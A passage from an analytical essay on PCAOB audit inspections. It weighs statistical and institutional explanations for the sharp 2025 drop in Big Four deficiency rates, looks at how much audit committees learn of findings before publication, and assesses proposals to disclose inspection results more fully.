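| Big Four combined | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
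| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

The combined Big Four rate was also 26 percent in 2022, when EY's was 46 percent.

A reader might conclude that PricewaterhouseCoopers did better audits than KPMG in 2025. The difference is two audits. To see how much chance could matter, suppose for now that inspectors drew each firm's 64 audits at random. Adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly with so few findings, and would put Deloitte's lower limit below zero. Wilson's formula for a 95 percent interval avoids this:

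interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the deficiency rate, n is the number of audits inspected and z is 1.96. For PricewaterhouseCoopers, p is 6/64, and the formula gives 11.7 percent plus or minus 7.3 points, or about 4 to 19 percent. For KPMG, p is 8/64, and the interval is about 6 to 23 percent. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and the difference between the two firms has a t-statistic of only 0.6.

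Even the best and worst of the four firms are hard to tell apart. The interval for both Deloitte and EY runs from about 2 to 13 percent, and the difference between either firm and KPMG has a t-statistic of 1.6. The gap between Deloitte and BDO is too wide to be due to chance (t = 3.8), though it may partly reflect differences in their clients.

The interval is only a rough guide because inspectors did not select all the audits at random. It accounts for chance in which audits were selected, but not for inspectors favoring riskier ones. According to EY's report, from 2023 to 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of the 139 EY audits they selected by risk (28 percent), but in only 4 of the 48 they selected at random or through the target team (8 percent). EY's overall rate therefore probably overstates how often an ordinary client's audit is deficient.

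The random selections are the natural basis for a fair estimate, but there were far too few of them at EY, with only 10 in 2023 and 12 in each of the next two years. EY had no findings among the 12 in 2025, but by the same formula, its true rate across all its clients could be anywhere from zero to 24 percent.

The selection is not equivalent from firm to firm either. One firm's risky clients may be banks, for example, and another's retailers. Inspectors also examined revenue in 51 of Deloitte's 64 audits but only 42 of EY's, so they had more chances to find a fault in revenue at Deloitte.

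### Why the rate fell

Chance is a poor explanation for the fall in the Big Four's combined rate. Kramer, in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post, puts the odds of that fall at 1 in 14,000 and of EY's at 1 in 6,000. These are the odds of so large a fall if nothing had changed, not the odds that chance caused it. The counts in the table give t-statistics of 3.9 and 3.6, consistent with his figures. The falls at Deloitte, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers could each be due to chance.

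It helps to split the published rate into three parts:

published rate = share of inspected audits that are faulty × share of those that inspectors write up × share of write-ups that survive to publication

EY's published deficiency rate fell from 28 percent in 2024 to 5 percent in 2025. The 2024 rate would result if 35 percent of EY's inspected audits were faulty, inspectors wrote up 90 percent of the faulty audits, and 90 percent of those write-ups survived into the published report. If the other two shares stayed the same, EY could have reached 5 percent by cutting its faulty audits to 6 percent. But the rate would also have fallen to 5 percent with no improvement in the audits if only 15 percent of the write-ups had survived.

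#### Kramer's case for a laxer regulator

Kramer suspects that the second or third share has fallen. He notes that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In July 2026, a law firm advised audit firms that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. The PCAOB had celebrated the previous year's smaller improvement with a press release and a staff study, but in August it did not explain the larger one.

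Kramer also finds the reports' dates odd. All four reports in the previous cycle had the same date. This time, Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated May 21, PricewaterhouseCoopers's June 12 and EY's July 22. Even if new Board members needed time to settle in, that would not explain why they approved two reports nine weeks before the last. He thinks firms may have been contesting findings in the meantime.

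A firm can try to get a finding removed by persuading the inspectors, objecting to the draft report or, once the Board has approved the report, asking the SEC for a review. All three routes are confidential. Under SEC Rule 140, the SEC may refuse the request. If it accepts, the PCAOB may respond, and the SEC must decide whether the finding was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that makes reversal unlikely.

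Kramer thinks the Board is the more likely route. While an SEC review is pending, Rule 140 normally requires the PCAOB to publish the uncontested parts of the report. It appears to have done this for KPMG in the past, but it published no partial reports this year. Either no firm went to the SEC, or the SEC told the PCAOB to depart from the usual practice.

Kramer admits that this account involves "piling one speculation on top of another", though he finds it even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to better audits. The dates support his account only weakly. Deloitte's report was among the first, and its rate is as low as EY's, so a low rate did not always come with a long delay. Kramer anticipates this point and suggests that Deloitte may also have objected but had an easier case. That is possible, but then his theory fits both early and late reports.

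#### Evidence that the audits improved

The improvement was visible before the new Board members arrived, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that findings were removed late. In September 2025, acting chair George Botic said that preliminary results showed lower deficiency rates at the six largest firms (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). In October, EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025) forecast a deficiency rate below 10 percent. The new chair and another new member took office in February 2026.

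A rate below 10 percent means at most six deficient audits out of 64. EY had 18 the year before and ended with three. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had already told the firm, the new Board accounts for at most three of the 15 fewer deficient audits. EY may have allowed for challenges it expected to win, and inspectors may already have become more lenient during 2025, when the PCAOB was under political pressure and its previous chair resigned. But for leniency to explain the drop from 18 to six, inspectors would have had to let through about two thirds of the faulty EY audits they would have written up a year earlier, which is a much bolder claim than that a few findings were removed at the end.

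Kramer also argues that the fall was too steep to fit the existing trend. If the decline from 2023 to 2024 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14 percent in 2025, and extending the trend from 2022 gives 17 percent. The actual rate was 8 percent. Both forecasts are unreliable. The first rests on only two points, each with its own sampling error, and its gap from the actual rate has a t-statistic of about 1. The gap from 17 percent is harder to attribute to chance, but both trend lines start when rates were unusually high. Ho gives combined Big Four rates of 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, so 8 percent is less unusual than a comparison with 2022 suggests.

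EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, more standardized methods, and central teams that handle difficult areas. It reports 13,804 audit professionals in the United States in fiscal 2025, up from 11,270 two years earlier, though part of the increase may come from moving IT specialists into the audit practice. EY has an interest in this explanation, and it has not published anything that separates the effect of the investment from other causes.

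Some of EY's improvement may have come from losing clients. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted as *EY's AuditClean Up* (2025), reports a net loss of 101 listed clients between January 2023 and June 2025. An EY executive said the reduction was intended to speed up improvements in audit quality.

Dropping difficult clients can lower a firm's deficiency rate without making any audit better. Suppose inspectors review 64 of a firm's audits and find deficiencies in 12 of the 24 for difficult clients and 4 of the other 40, a rate of 25 percent. If the firm drops the difficult clients and inspectors choose 64 of its remaining audits, the rate falls to about 10 percent. The dropped clients still need auditors, and their new ones may do no better. Dropping clients can't explain the improvement across the Big Four, however, because three of the four firms gained clients over the same period.

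#### The staff report of October 2026

In October, PCAOB staff published results for all the firms inspected in 2025. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the rates for each group:

| Group of audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms inspected annually, outside the global networks | 52% | 18% |
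| US firms inspected triennially, outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

Annually inspected firms outside the networks improved by 34 percentage points, nearly three times as much as the Big Four. Greater leniency towards all firms would explain these figures better than Kramer's suspicion that the regulators had favoured the largest and most politically influential firms. The figures for triennially inspected firms are harder to interpret because a different set of firms is inspected each year.

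General leniency also has a weakness as an explanation, because the deficiency rate for non-US firms in the global networks rose slightly. PCAOB staff also still found fault with 66 percent of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Results from Canada suggest that the cause lay in the United States. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), reported significant findings in 23 percent of the audits it inspected in 2025, compared with 24 percent in 2024. If new technology or methods had improved audits across the global networks, their firms in Canada and other foreign countries should have improved somewhat too. That leaves changes at American firms, such as those at EY, or changes in how inspectors treated American firms.

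The staff report does not resolve this question. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's new chair, said it was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

### What a reader can infer from a change in the rate

Before treating a change in a firm's deficiency rate as a change in audit quality, a reader needs to know whether it is larger than chance would produce. For a firm with 64 inspected audits and a rate of 20 percent, the rate would have to fall to about 8 percent before the change could be distinguished from chance. Most yearly changes at a single Big Four firm are smaller than this drop of about 12 percentage points.

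The reports on the largest firms partly show whether inspectors looked at similar work in both years. In both 2024 and 2025, 48 of EY's inspected audits were selected by risk, 12 at random and four by the target team. Inspectors reviewed revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found nine deficient, while in 2025 they reviewed it in 42 and found one deficient. For inventory, they found three deficient audits out of 19 in 2024 and none out of 20 in 2025. A shift to easier areas therefore does not explain the fall in EY's rate, though inspectors may have chosen easier clients within each group.

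If the work was similar and the change in the deficiency rate is large, either the audits changed or the PCAOB judged them differently. Better audits probably account for a good part of the fall in the Big Four's rates in 2025, since the improvement was visible so early and extended to many smaller firms. But nobody outside the PCAOB and the firms can say how large a part. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 to three, but that does not mean its audits became six times as reliable.

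An audit committee could learn more by asking its auditor what the draft report contained. Investors will have to wait to see how many companies restate their accounts. If the audits inspected in 2025 were better, fewer of those companies should eventually issue restatements than in earlier years, whoever finds the errors. Later deficiency rates may be less helpful because the new Board plans to give more weight to firms' quality control and less to individual audits.

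## Whether audit committees know the findings before the public does

An audit committee can learn of PCAOB inspection findings from its auditor, which hears of them months before the report is published and may pass them on. Lennox and Pittman found no reaction from clients after publication. If most committees had already learned of the findings from their auditors, they may have acted earlier, and the lack of reaction does not show that the findings were worthless. If committees had heard nothing privately, the lack of reaction means that they missed the reports or thought them unimportant.

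Many audit committees at large companies hear about inspections from their auditors, but how much they hear depends on the audit firm and on what the committee asks. When a firm has serious quality control problems, its clients seem to react before the PCAOB publishes the criticism. There is less evidence that they react because the firm told them.

### How early knowledge hides a reaction

The share of clients that leave an audit firm because of a published report can be split into three parts:

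share leaving after publication = share not yet told × share of those that read the report × share of readers that leave

To tell whether clients knew of a serious finding before the report was published, a researcher has to look at departures before publication as well as after. Suppose that 10 percent of clients would leave on learning of the finding. If the firm has already told 80 percent of its clients and half of the others read the report, 1 percent of all clients leave after publication (0.2 × 0.5 × 10 percent). The same share leaves if the firm has told nobody and only a tenth of its clients read the report (1 × 0.1 × 10 percent). But in the first case, another 8 percent had already left before publication.

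Lennox and Pittman found no link between the findings and client changes around the end of the inspectors' fieldwork. This is some evidence against early knowledge, at least among clients of small firms between 2005 and 2007. Aobdia's later study of individual audits suggests the opposite, because clients whose own audits had findings were more likely to change auditors, even though the reports did not name them.

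### What the auditor may tell the committee

According to Davis Polk's *The PCAOB Urges Audit Committees to Ask Auditors Tough Questions*, the PCAOB cannot tell an audit committee about nonpublic findings, even those on its own company's audit, or require the audit firm to do so. But neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the PCAOB's rules prevent a firm from sharing such findings with its clients' audit committees, according to a PCAOB statement that Kramer cites in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post.

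In August 2012, the PCAOB published *Information for Audit Committees about the PCAOB Inspection Process*. Some committees had told the PCAOB that their auditors declined to discuss inspection results, according to FM magazine's *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms* (2012). Compliance Week described "persistent reports" of auditors stonewalling committees. When the PCAOB announced the release, chairman James Doty encouraged firms to talk candidly with committees, including about the problematic parts of nonpublic information (PCAOB, 2012).

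Cydney Posner, in *PCAOB Issues Advice to Audit Committees about the PCAOB Inspection Process*, reproduces the four questions that the release suggests committees ask:

- Did the PCAOB select the company's audit for inspection?
- Did it find deficiencies in other audits that raised similar accounting or auditing issues?
- How did the audit firm respond to the findings?
- What topics do the Part II findings cover?

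In the release, the PCAOB also warns committees to be sceptical of three answers from audit firms. A firm may say a finding was only a documentation problem, but the PCAOB says it gives firms a chance to describe work they did but did not record. A firm may call the finding a difference in professional judgement, but the PCAOB says it does not report disagreements over reasonable judgements. Or a firm may say it dealt with the criticism "in accordance with PCAOB standards", which could mean that it did more work or that it decided none was needed. These warnings are useful, but the PCAOB is defending its own findings, and a firm that disputes one may sometimes be right.

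Audit committees have a practical reason to ask about findings early, because the PCAOB routinely passes information about particular companies to the SEC, including possible misstatements. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned that a deficiency forwarded this way could be the first step towards a restatement.

A committee that asks may also learn of criticism that never reaches the public. McAlister, Wiltsie and Hitchcock of Deloitte note in *Information for audit committees about the PCAOB inspection process* (2012) that the draft report may omit some of the concerns in the inspectors' comment forms or word them differently. Kramer suggests that committees ask how the draft differed from the published report and request the comment forms for any findings that the PCAOB dropped. Committees could also ask for the firm's letters challenging the findings.

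### What a firm need not volunteer

The audit profession has voluntary guidance on what firms should tell audit committees about inspections. The Center for Audit Quality's *Discussions with Audit Committees About Inspection Findings and Quality Control Matters* (2019) advises a firm to tell the committee promptly when the PCAOB selects its company's audit, and to report on progress until the final report. The firm should explain any finding on that audit and what further work it did in response, or why it did none. It should also say whether findings on other clients' audits involve similar issues.

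The Center is more cautious about Part II. It accepts that firms may decide not to hand over a copy, mainly because doing so might waive the legal privilege that Sarbanes-Oxley gives to inspection material. That privilege helps keep the material out of lawsuits, and shareholders' lawyers already use the public findings against audit firms. The Center also suggests that a firm consider taking legal advice before it discusses Part II issues with a committee. A committee may therefore hear what the firm is changing but not exactly what the inspectors criticized.

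The New York Stock Exchange approaches the matter from the company's side. Its listing manual, quoted in the NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*, requires the audit committee to obtain and review a report from the auditor at least once a year. The auditor must describe:

- the firm's internal quality control procedures
- any material issues from its latest internal quality control review or peer review
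- any material issues from inquiries or investigations by governmental or professional authorities in the past five years that concerned one or more of its audits
- the steps it took to deal with these issues
- all its relationships with the company.

Kramer thinks auditors would have to include PCAOB findings in this report, whether or not the PCAOB published them. That seems right for a serious finding on an audit. But the auditor has to judge which issues are "material", and criticism of how the firm trains or promotes its partners may not count as an issue about particular audits. Because the report need only be annual, a committee may also wait months to hear of a new finding.

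*Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* goes further. Two lawyers at Foley & Lardner wrote it after hosting Botic, now a member of the PCAOB's board. They say that no rule requires anyone to tell directors about the findings, so directors may not hear about them unless they ask. This is too strong for companies on the New York Stock Exchange, but no rule requires the PCAOB or the audit firm to alert a committee as soon as a finding arises. The two lawyers advise boards, though not usually on auditor oversight, and they say this point changed how they thought about the subject, so some directors probably don't know it either.

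### Client reactions to the release of Part II

Part II of an inspection report is the clearest test of what clients know in advance, because at least a year passes before any of its criticism becomes public. Clients should react before publication if they already know of the criticism, and at publication if they don't.

In 2014, Albert Nagy found that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB released Part II of their inspection reports. This suggests that clients learned something from the release and took it seriously.

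Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, re-examined the evidence that clients react to the release of Part II. They used a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change at affected firms with the change at other firms over the same period. After controlling for each firm's change in market share in the previous year, they found no evidence of a reaction.

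This control matters because a firm may already have been losing clients before the release. If a firm with 40 clients loses four in the year before the release and four in the year after, while similar firms lose none, comparing only the second year would attribute four departures to the release, even though the firm might have lost those clients anyway. Lennox and Pittman found that firms losing clients tend to keep losing them, which supports using the control.

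The control could also hide a real reaction. Perhaps only the four clients that left in the first year had already heard the news, and the PCAOB's release caused the later departures by telling the others.

Buslepp and colleagues then looked at when the losses occurred. Firms criticized in Part II for their audit performance lost market share after Part I came out. Firms criticized for their management lost it after the 12 months allowed for remediation, but before Part II came out. The researchers conclude that clients knew what Part II contained before its release.

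The client losses after Part I are weak evidence for this conclusion. A firm criticized in Part II for its audit performance probably also has findings on individual audits in Part I, and clients may have left because of those. The losses at firms with management problems are better evidence, because Part I does not cover how a firm is run. By then, the firm may also have had signs that the PCAOB was dissatisfied with its remediation, and the 2012 release suggests that committees ask about this. But badly managed firms may lose clients for other reasons, such as poor service or partners leaving.

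Chance is another possible explanation. Two kinds of criticism and three periods (after Part I, after the remediation deadline and after Part II) allow six tests. If clients never reacted and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result significant at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

#### Small firms

*Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (Udeh, 2017) covers 158 Part II disclosures between 2004 and 2012, focusing on US firms inspected triennially. Auditor dismissals and resignations both occurred mostly within the first year after the disclosure. Because the count starts at the disclosure, it cannot show how many clients left earlier, which limits the support this timing gives Nagy.

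Some of these clients may also have left because their auditor was giving up audits of listed companies. A firm that deregisters from the PCAOB can no longer do these audits, and the number of published quality control deficiencies affected firms' decisions to deregister. Clients were more likely to dismiss firms that later deregistered. They may have known the firm was about to deregister, or the firm may have deregistered because it had lost its clients.

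Udeh's results could still reflect a reaction to publication. Her sample ends in 2012, when the PCAOB first suggested what audit committees should ask, so the companies in it may have heard less from their auditors than clients do now.

Clients of small firms could also learn of criticism from the public inspection reports, which were worded differently depending on whether inspectors had found quality control defects. Long before the PCAOB published the content of the criticism, a careful reader could tell that it existed. Even if clients left early, the audit firm may not have told them anything.

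#### Large firms

For annually inspected firms, the best evidence concerns fees. In *No news is bad news*, Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018) studied the years from 2007 to 2015, when the PCAOB released Part II reports one to four years later than expected. They measured changes from the earliest date the PCAOB could have released each report, 12 months after Part I. Audit fees fell after that date, which they interpret as a loss of reputation. Clients' financial reporting quality improved over the same period, so the lower fees do not seem to reflect less careful audits.

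This fits the idea that large clients learn of problems early and use them to bargain for lower fees rather than change auditors, which many would find hard. However, the study period includes the financial crisis, when companies had other reasons to demand lower fees. Fees also rose three years after the actual release, which could reflect the cost of better audits but would be odd if the release had damaged the firms' reputations again.

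The long delays may also explain the lack of reaction to Part II. Even clients reading the criticism for the first time may have dismissed it as out of date, because it described the firm's quality control several years earlier.

#### Which account the evidence favours

Buslepp and colleagues' account of the timing is better supported than Nagy's, because their control deals with an obvious problem and Johnson and colleagues found an early reaction in a different measure. But the timing does not show that clients knew what Part II contained. Clients may have left because of Part I or because they were unhappy with their auditor's service.

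An audit committee may know about a criticism in Part II before the PCAOB releases it. Shareholders have no auditor to brief them, so the release may still be news to them, as Chen and Conaway's results on foreign component auditors suggest.

### What committee members say about the reports

Interviews provide more direct evidence that auditors brief their clients. In the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026), many of the roughly 250 chairs said the audit firm was their main source of information about inspections. Firms presented the results in slides, summaries or discussions, which varied in depth and openness.

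Chairs said that in some of these briefings firms had shared deficiencies in their quality control systems, which led to fuller discussions of causes, training and other remedies. These accounts are the clearest evidence that committees hear about at least some of the matters in Part II before the public does. But some chairs were frustrated by the timing of the reports, especially Part II, so the briefings evidently did not tell them everything they wanted to know.

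Sixty-five percent of the chairs said they had reviewed their audit firm's latest inspection report or information on the PCAOB's website. This figure includes chairs who had only looked at the website, so the share that had read the report itself could be much lower. Chairs said they regularly considered inspection results when assessing their auditors, but that the results were not necessarily decisive.

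The sample limits what the interviews can show. About 82 percent of the chairs came from clients of the six largest firms. Fewer than 1 percent, at most two or three people, came from clients of triennially inspected US firms, the part of the market where the evidence of client switching is strongest.

The chairs may also have paid more attention to inspections than most audit committee chairs do. Every year, PCAOB staff interview chairs of companies whose audits they are inspecting (PCAOB, 2025), and these chairs have an unusually good reason to discuss inspections. This may help explain why inspection reports were among the subjects that chairs spent the most time discussing with their auditors in 2024 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Issues Spotlight on 2024 Conversations with Audit Committee Chairs*, 2025).

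#### The claim that committees ignore the reports

The claim that audit committees often miss or ignore inspection reports is less well supported. It comes from a meeting of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group on April 29, 2026, which CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem* described the following month. PCAOB chair Logothetis told the group that he had asked representatives of the six largest audit firms how audit committees worked with the PCAOB, and one replied that "the audit committees have tuned out the PCAOB".

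This remark is secondhand and comes from an unnamed person at a firm the PCAOB inspects, and such a firm may like the idea that its clients ignore the inspectors. The remark is also about the PCAOB in general, so it is weak evidence of whether audit committees read the inspection reports.

Members of the advisory group said that committees do not always receive the reports and do not necessarily find them useful. Ken Goldman, a former chief financial officer of Yahoo, said that he has to request them. He wanted the PCAOB to make firms give committees the reports every year, and to separate genuine errors from "paperwork issues". Diana Glassman of the investment manager Federated Hermes called the reports "very noisy". Some committees therefore probably miss the reports or get little from them, but CFO Brew gives no figures for how many.

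Advice to directors also suggests that audit committees still cannot rely on auditors to tell them about findings privately. *Five Questions to Ask the External Auditor About PCAOB Inspections* (Teitelbaum, 2025), written for the Center for Audit Quality, advises committee members to ask whether any findings concerned their industry and how the findings affect the team on their audit. Thirteen years after the PCAOB's release, the profession was still telling committees to ask for this information, even though the profession's own guidance encourages firms to volunteer it.

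Experiments with audit committee members could show how members use inspection results, but not whether they look for them. In their exercise, Doxey and colleagues showed members an inspection record, and the members' choices show how much weight they gave it. A real committee first has to read the report or hear about it from the auditor.

### Telling prior knowledge from inattention

A short survey could separate the two explanations. Just before a report comes out, researchers could ask a random sample of committee chairs whether the PCAOB inspected their company's audit, whether the inspection led to any findings, and roughly how many deficient audits the PCAOB found at their audit firm. A month after publication, they could ask a different random sample the same questions, because the first survey might prompt chairs to look for the report.

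If most chairs in the first sample knew the answers, their auditors had probably told them. If few chairs in either sample knew, the findings were not reaching committees. A large rise in the share who knew between the two surveys would mean that chairs had learned from the published reports, directly or through their auditors.

The PCAOB could also run an experiment by sending critical reports directly to a random half of the audit committees whose auditors were criticized. If committees react too little because they miss the reports, those that receive them should dismiss their auditors more often than the rest. If committees already know the findings, sending the reports should make little difference.

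Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 5 percent of clients normally dismiss their auditor in a year, and the report raises this to 10 percent among clients that would otherwise have missed it. Researchers would need about 430 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If half of the committees already knew the findings, the average difference would shrink to 2.5 percentage points, and each group would need about 1,500 companies. It would be easier to measure whether committees questioned the auditor about the findings, which they can do with almost no effort.

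Confidential records could answer this question without an experiment. The PCAOB knows when inspectors gave the audit firm each comment form, and committee minutes would show when the firm told the client. If clients with findings on their own audits were more likely than clients with clean inspections to leave between that conversation and publication, private knowledge would be the likely cause. Researchers could also compare such departures before and after August 2012, when the PCAOB told committees what to ask their auditors. If auditors' briefings cause clients to leave before publication, these departures should have become more common after that date.

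## Whether fuller disclosure would inform readers or weaken inspections

If audit committees and investors learn too little from inspection reports, one remedy is to publish more. Supporters of fuller disclosure want the PCAOB to name audit clients, rate audit firms, publish its criticisms of their quality control, and report faster. Defenders of confidentiality say disclosure would harm companies whose accounts are correct and make audit firms less willing to cooperate with inspectors.

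Publishing reports sooner is the easiest change to justify, because it would help investors and have few drawbacks. Naming clients would probably give investors the most information, but it would harm some companies. It is much less clear whether immediately publishing criticism of audit firms' quality control would do more good than harm, and only Congress could allow it.

### What the law forbids and what the Board left out

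J. Robert Brown Jr., then a PCAOB Board member, argued for disclosure in a July 2020 speech to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. He said in the speech, which the PCAOB published, that the law leaves the form and content of inspection reports mostly to the Board.

The law forbids the PCAOB to publish criticism of a firm's quality control during the 12 months the firm has to fix the problems, but allows other descriptions of quality control. The PCAOB's first reports on the Big Four, in 2004, included some, such as discussions of how consistently local offices followed national policies. The Board then dropped these passages because it feared that a description without the criticism would mislead readers. Brown thought this problem could be solved, and noted that investors had asked for more openness about quality control.

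The law on client names is less clear. Section 105(b)(5)(A) protects "all documents and information prepared or received by or specifically for the Board" in an inspection. Brown reads this as mainly protecting what audit firms hand over. The PCAOB draws up the list of inspected clients itself, and firms already disclose their clients in an annual filing. His reading is plausible, but the word "prepared" could also cover the PCAOB's own list.

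Members of the original Board disagreed about whether inspection reports should name audit clients. Kayla Gillan, one of those members, told the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that she had favoured naming them. The SEC opposed it and worried about the effect on share prices. A Board that wanted to name clients today would probably need the SEC's support.

Neither provision seems to prevent the PCAOB from rating a firm on its inspected audits. But a bad rating of the firm's quality control would be a criticism and would have to stay private for 12 months. If the PCAOB published only the good ratings, readers could work out which firms had bad ones.

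### Naming the inspected client

Brown expected several groups to use the clients' names. Audit committees would learn of findings on their companies' audits even if their auditors didn't tell them, and shareholders could consider the findings when they traded or voted. A lead auditor would find out if inspectors had criticized a foreign affiliate's work on its audit. Researchers could study individual audits without confidential data. Brown also thought firms would do better work to avoid having a deficient audit publicly linked to a client.

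The evidence that fuller disclosure would inform readers is strongest for investors. Share prices already react to inspection reports on audit firms with so few clients that outsiders can identify the company whose audit was inspected. Those companies are small, however, and a multinational's share price might react less.

Brown also suggested the milder option of listing all the inspected clients without saying which audits were deficient. Even this list would give investors information about individual clients. In the Deloitte example, assume that investors would take 5 percent off the share price of a company they knew had a deficient audit. With no clients named, the expected loss for any one client is less than 0.01 percent. For a client on a published list of 64 with three deficient audits, it would be 5 percent × 3/64, or 0.23 percent. Readers could refine the estimate by sector. If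 only six clients on the list made consumer staples and one of their audits was deficient, the expected loss for each of the six would be 0.83 percent.

His third option was to publish the list only every few years. That would let outsiders check how the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect, but the list would come too late for most investors.

The main objection to naming clients is that it could harm a company that has done nothing wrong, since few deficient audits lead to a restatement. Brown called the potential harm negligible, because the SEC often names clients when it takes action against auditors, and those clients seem to suffer little. But he gave no measurements of the harm, and he also argued that investors would use the names; if they do, some share prices will fall.

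A small fall in the client's share price would be fair, because in Aobdia's data the restatement rate was 5 percentage points higher after audits with findings than after those without. If a restatement costs 5 percent of a company's value, the extra risk is worth 5 percent × 5 percent, or 0.25 percent, which is $25 million for a company worth $10 billion. The fall would be unfair if investors took the finding as proof of an error and marked the shares down by the full 5 percent, 20 times as much. The PCAOB could reduce that danger by stating how serious each finding is. Clients of the smallest audit firms already run this risk, because readers can identify them even when reports leave out their names.

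### An overall rating

A rating would mostly help people who must choose an auditor but have little time to study reports, such as the audit committee of a small company. Under peer review, clients left firms with bad ratings, although few firms received one. According to Corporate Board Member's *Audit Committee Members Weigh In On PCAOB Strategic Priorities*, a group of audit committee members has made the more modest request that PCAOB reports separate severe findings from minor ones more clearly.

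Ratings may also encourage firms to improve their ratings instead of their audits. Firms' past behavior is good evidence that they will try. KPMG obtained confidential inspection lists even though no official rating was at stake. Under peer review, firms often changed reviewers after a bad opinion, and some worked on files before the reviewers saw them. A firm inspected by the PCAOB can't choose its inspectors or the audits they examine, so these tactics are harder now. But it could still improve its rating by dropping difficult clients.

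For the Big Four, chance is probably a bigger problem than gaming. Suppose the PCAOB rated a firm "good" if no more than six of its 64 inspected audits were deficient. A firm whose true deficiency rate was 10 percent would have a 54 percent chance of a good rating each year. Its rating would differ from the previous year's about half the time, even if the quality of its audits did not change. Combining several years' inspections would make the rating steadier but slower to show an improvement.

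### Publishing quality control criticism at once

Criticism of quality control would be most useful to people who rely on the largest firms, because it concerns the whole firm, so readers don't need to know which clients' audits were inspected. Weaknesses in quality control predicted client losses under peer review, and investors in multinationals reacted when foreign component auditors failed to fix such weaknesses.

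Defenders of the 12-month reprieve usually say it rewards a firm for fixing the problem. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, released in 2011 with criticism of Deloitte, the PCAOB said it takes firms' progress in those 12 months very seriously. If the PCAOB published its criticism immediately, a firm could no longer avoid the bad publicity by acting quickly. It would still have some reason to act, because it could later show clients that the PCAOB had accepted the remedy. It would also have more reason to prevent problems before inspectors arrived.

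In the recent *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, PCAOB staff examined how 34 firms responded to such criticism and found that firms were far more likely to satisfy the Board when a criticism was new than when it was repeated. This fits the idea that the threat of publication works, at least at first. But the staff give no success rates, and they have no comparison group because every firm could keep the criticism private by fixing the problem. The repeated problems may also have been harder to fix.

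Some of the unsuccessful efforts were feeble. In one case, only two of seven partners who review other teams' audits attended the training meant to improve those reviews. In another, a firm asserted that all its staff exercised due professional care, but it supplied no evidence.

A favourable decision doesn't prove that audits improved, either. The Board mainly judges what the firm did, and the staff say that strong measures can satisfy the Board even if the next inspection goes badly.

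Some criticism stays private longer because the PCAOB is slow to decide whether firms have fixed their problems, which it could change without Congress. According to slides by PCAOB staff, the Board has taken between four months and three years to decide after the 12 months firms get to fix problems. Criticism of a problem that a firm never fixed could therefore stay private for four years after the original report. The staff propose a target of four to nine months for the decision, which would get the criticism to readers sooner and still give firms their 12 months.

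### Publishing sooner

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets the timing of inspections but not of reports, as the consultancy StoneTurn points out in *Responding to PCAOB State of Flux* (2021). The number of reports the PCAOB issued fell from a peak of 344 in 2011 to 46 in 2020, leaving a large backlog.

Faster reports would help investors most. Share prices react more strongly to timely reports, and reports of audit deficiencies predict a larger discount when a company sells new shares only if they are from the previous two years. Audit committees would benefit less if their auditors had already told them the findings.

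The PCAOB could save some time by publishing each report when it is ready. Deloitte's latest report is dated May 21, 2026, so its 30 days to ask for an SEC review ended on about June 20. The PCAOB published the report 54 days later, together with the other large firms' reports, although staff had aimed for June 30. Separate publication dates would also help researchers measure how share prices react.

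Shortening the process much further would be harder, because firms need time to answer a draft and inspectors need time to check their answers. StoneTurn also warned that clearing the backlog would put more firms in their 12-month period at once and stretch the staff who assess their remedies. Those staff may now have even less time. Ellis (2026) reports in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent in the past year.

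### Candour with inspectors

Another argument for confidentiality is that auditors will speak less freely if their mistakes may become public. Shaun O'Malley, a former chairman of PricewaterhouseCoopers, asked Congress in 2002 to protect inspection materials, interviews and findings. Auditors have some reason to worry, because shareholders' lawyers use the published reports.

Inspectors rely mainly on work papers that firms must provide, which limits how much a firm can hide. They depend more on the firm's candour when they ask why a test was missing or what caused a fault. Publishing those conversations could do real damage to inspections, but none of the four changes requires it.

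There is little direct evidence on whether publishing findings makes firms less open. According to Ellis, the PCAOB began publishing independence problems that firms report themselves in 2023. Deloitte still reported 110 possible breaches in the latest cycle, but firms may have reported fewer than they would have without publication, and the reports did not name the clients.

Publicity may also make firms fight harder to have findings removed. The dispute over the 2025 results is hard to settle because firms contest findings in private. The PCAOB could publish the number of findings it dropped after a firm objected. Outsiders could then see how often firms succeeded without anyone's conversations with inspectors becoming public.

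### The PCAOB's plans at the end of 2026

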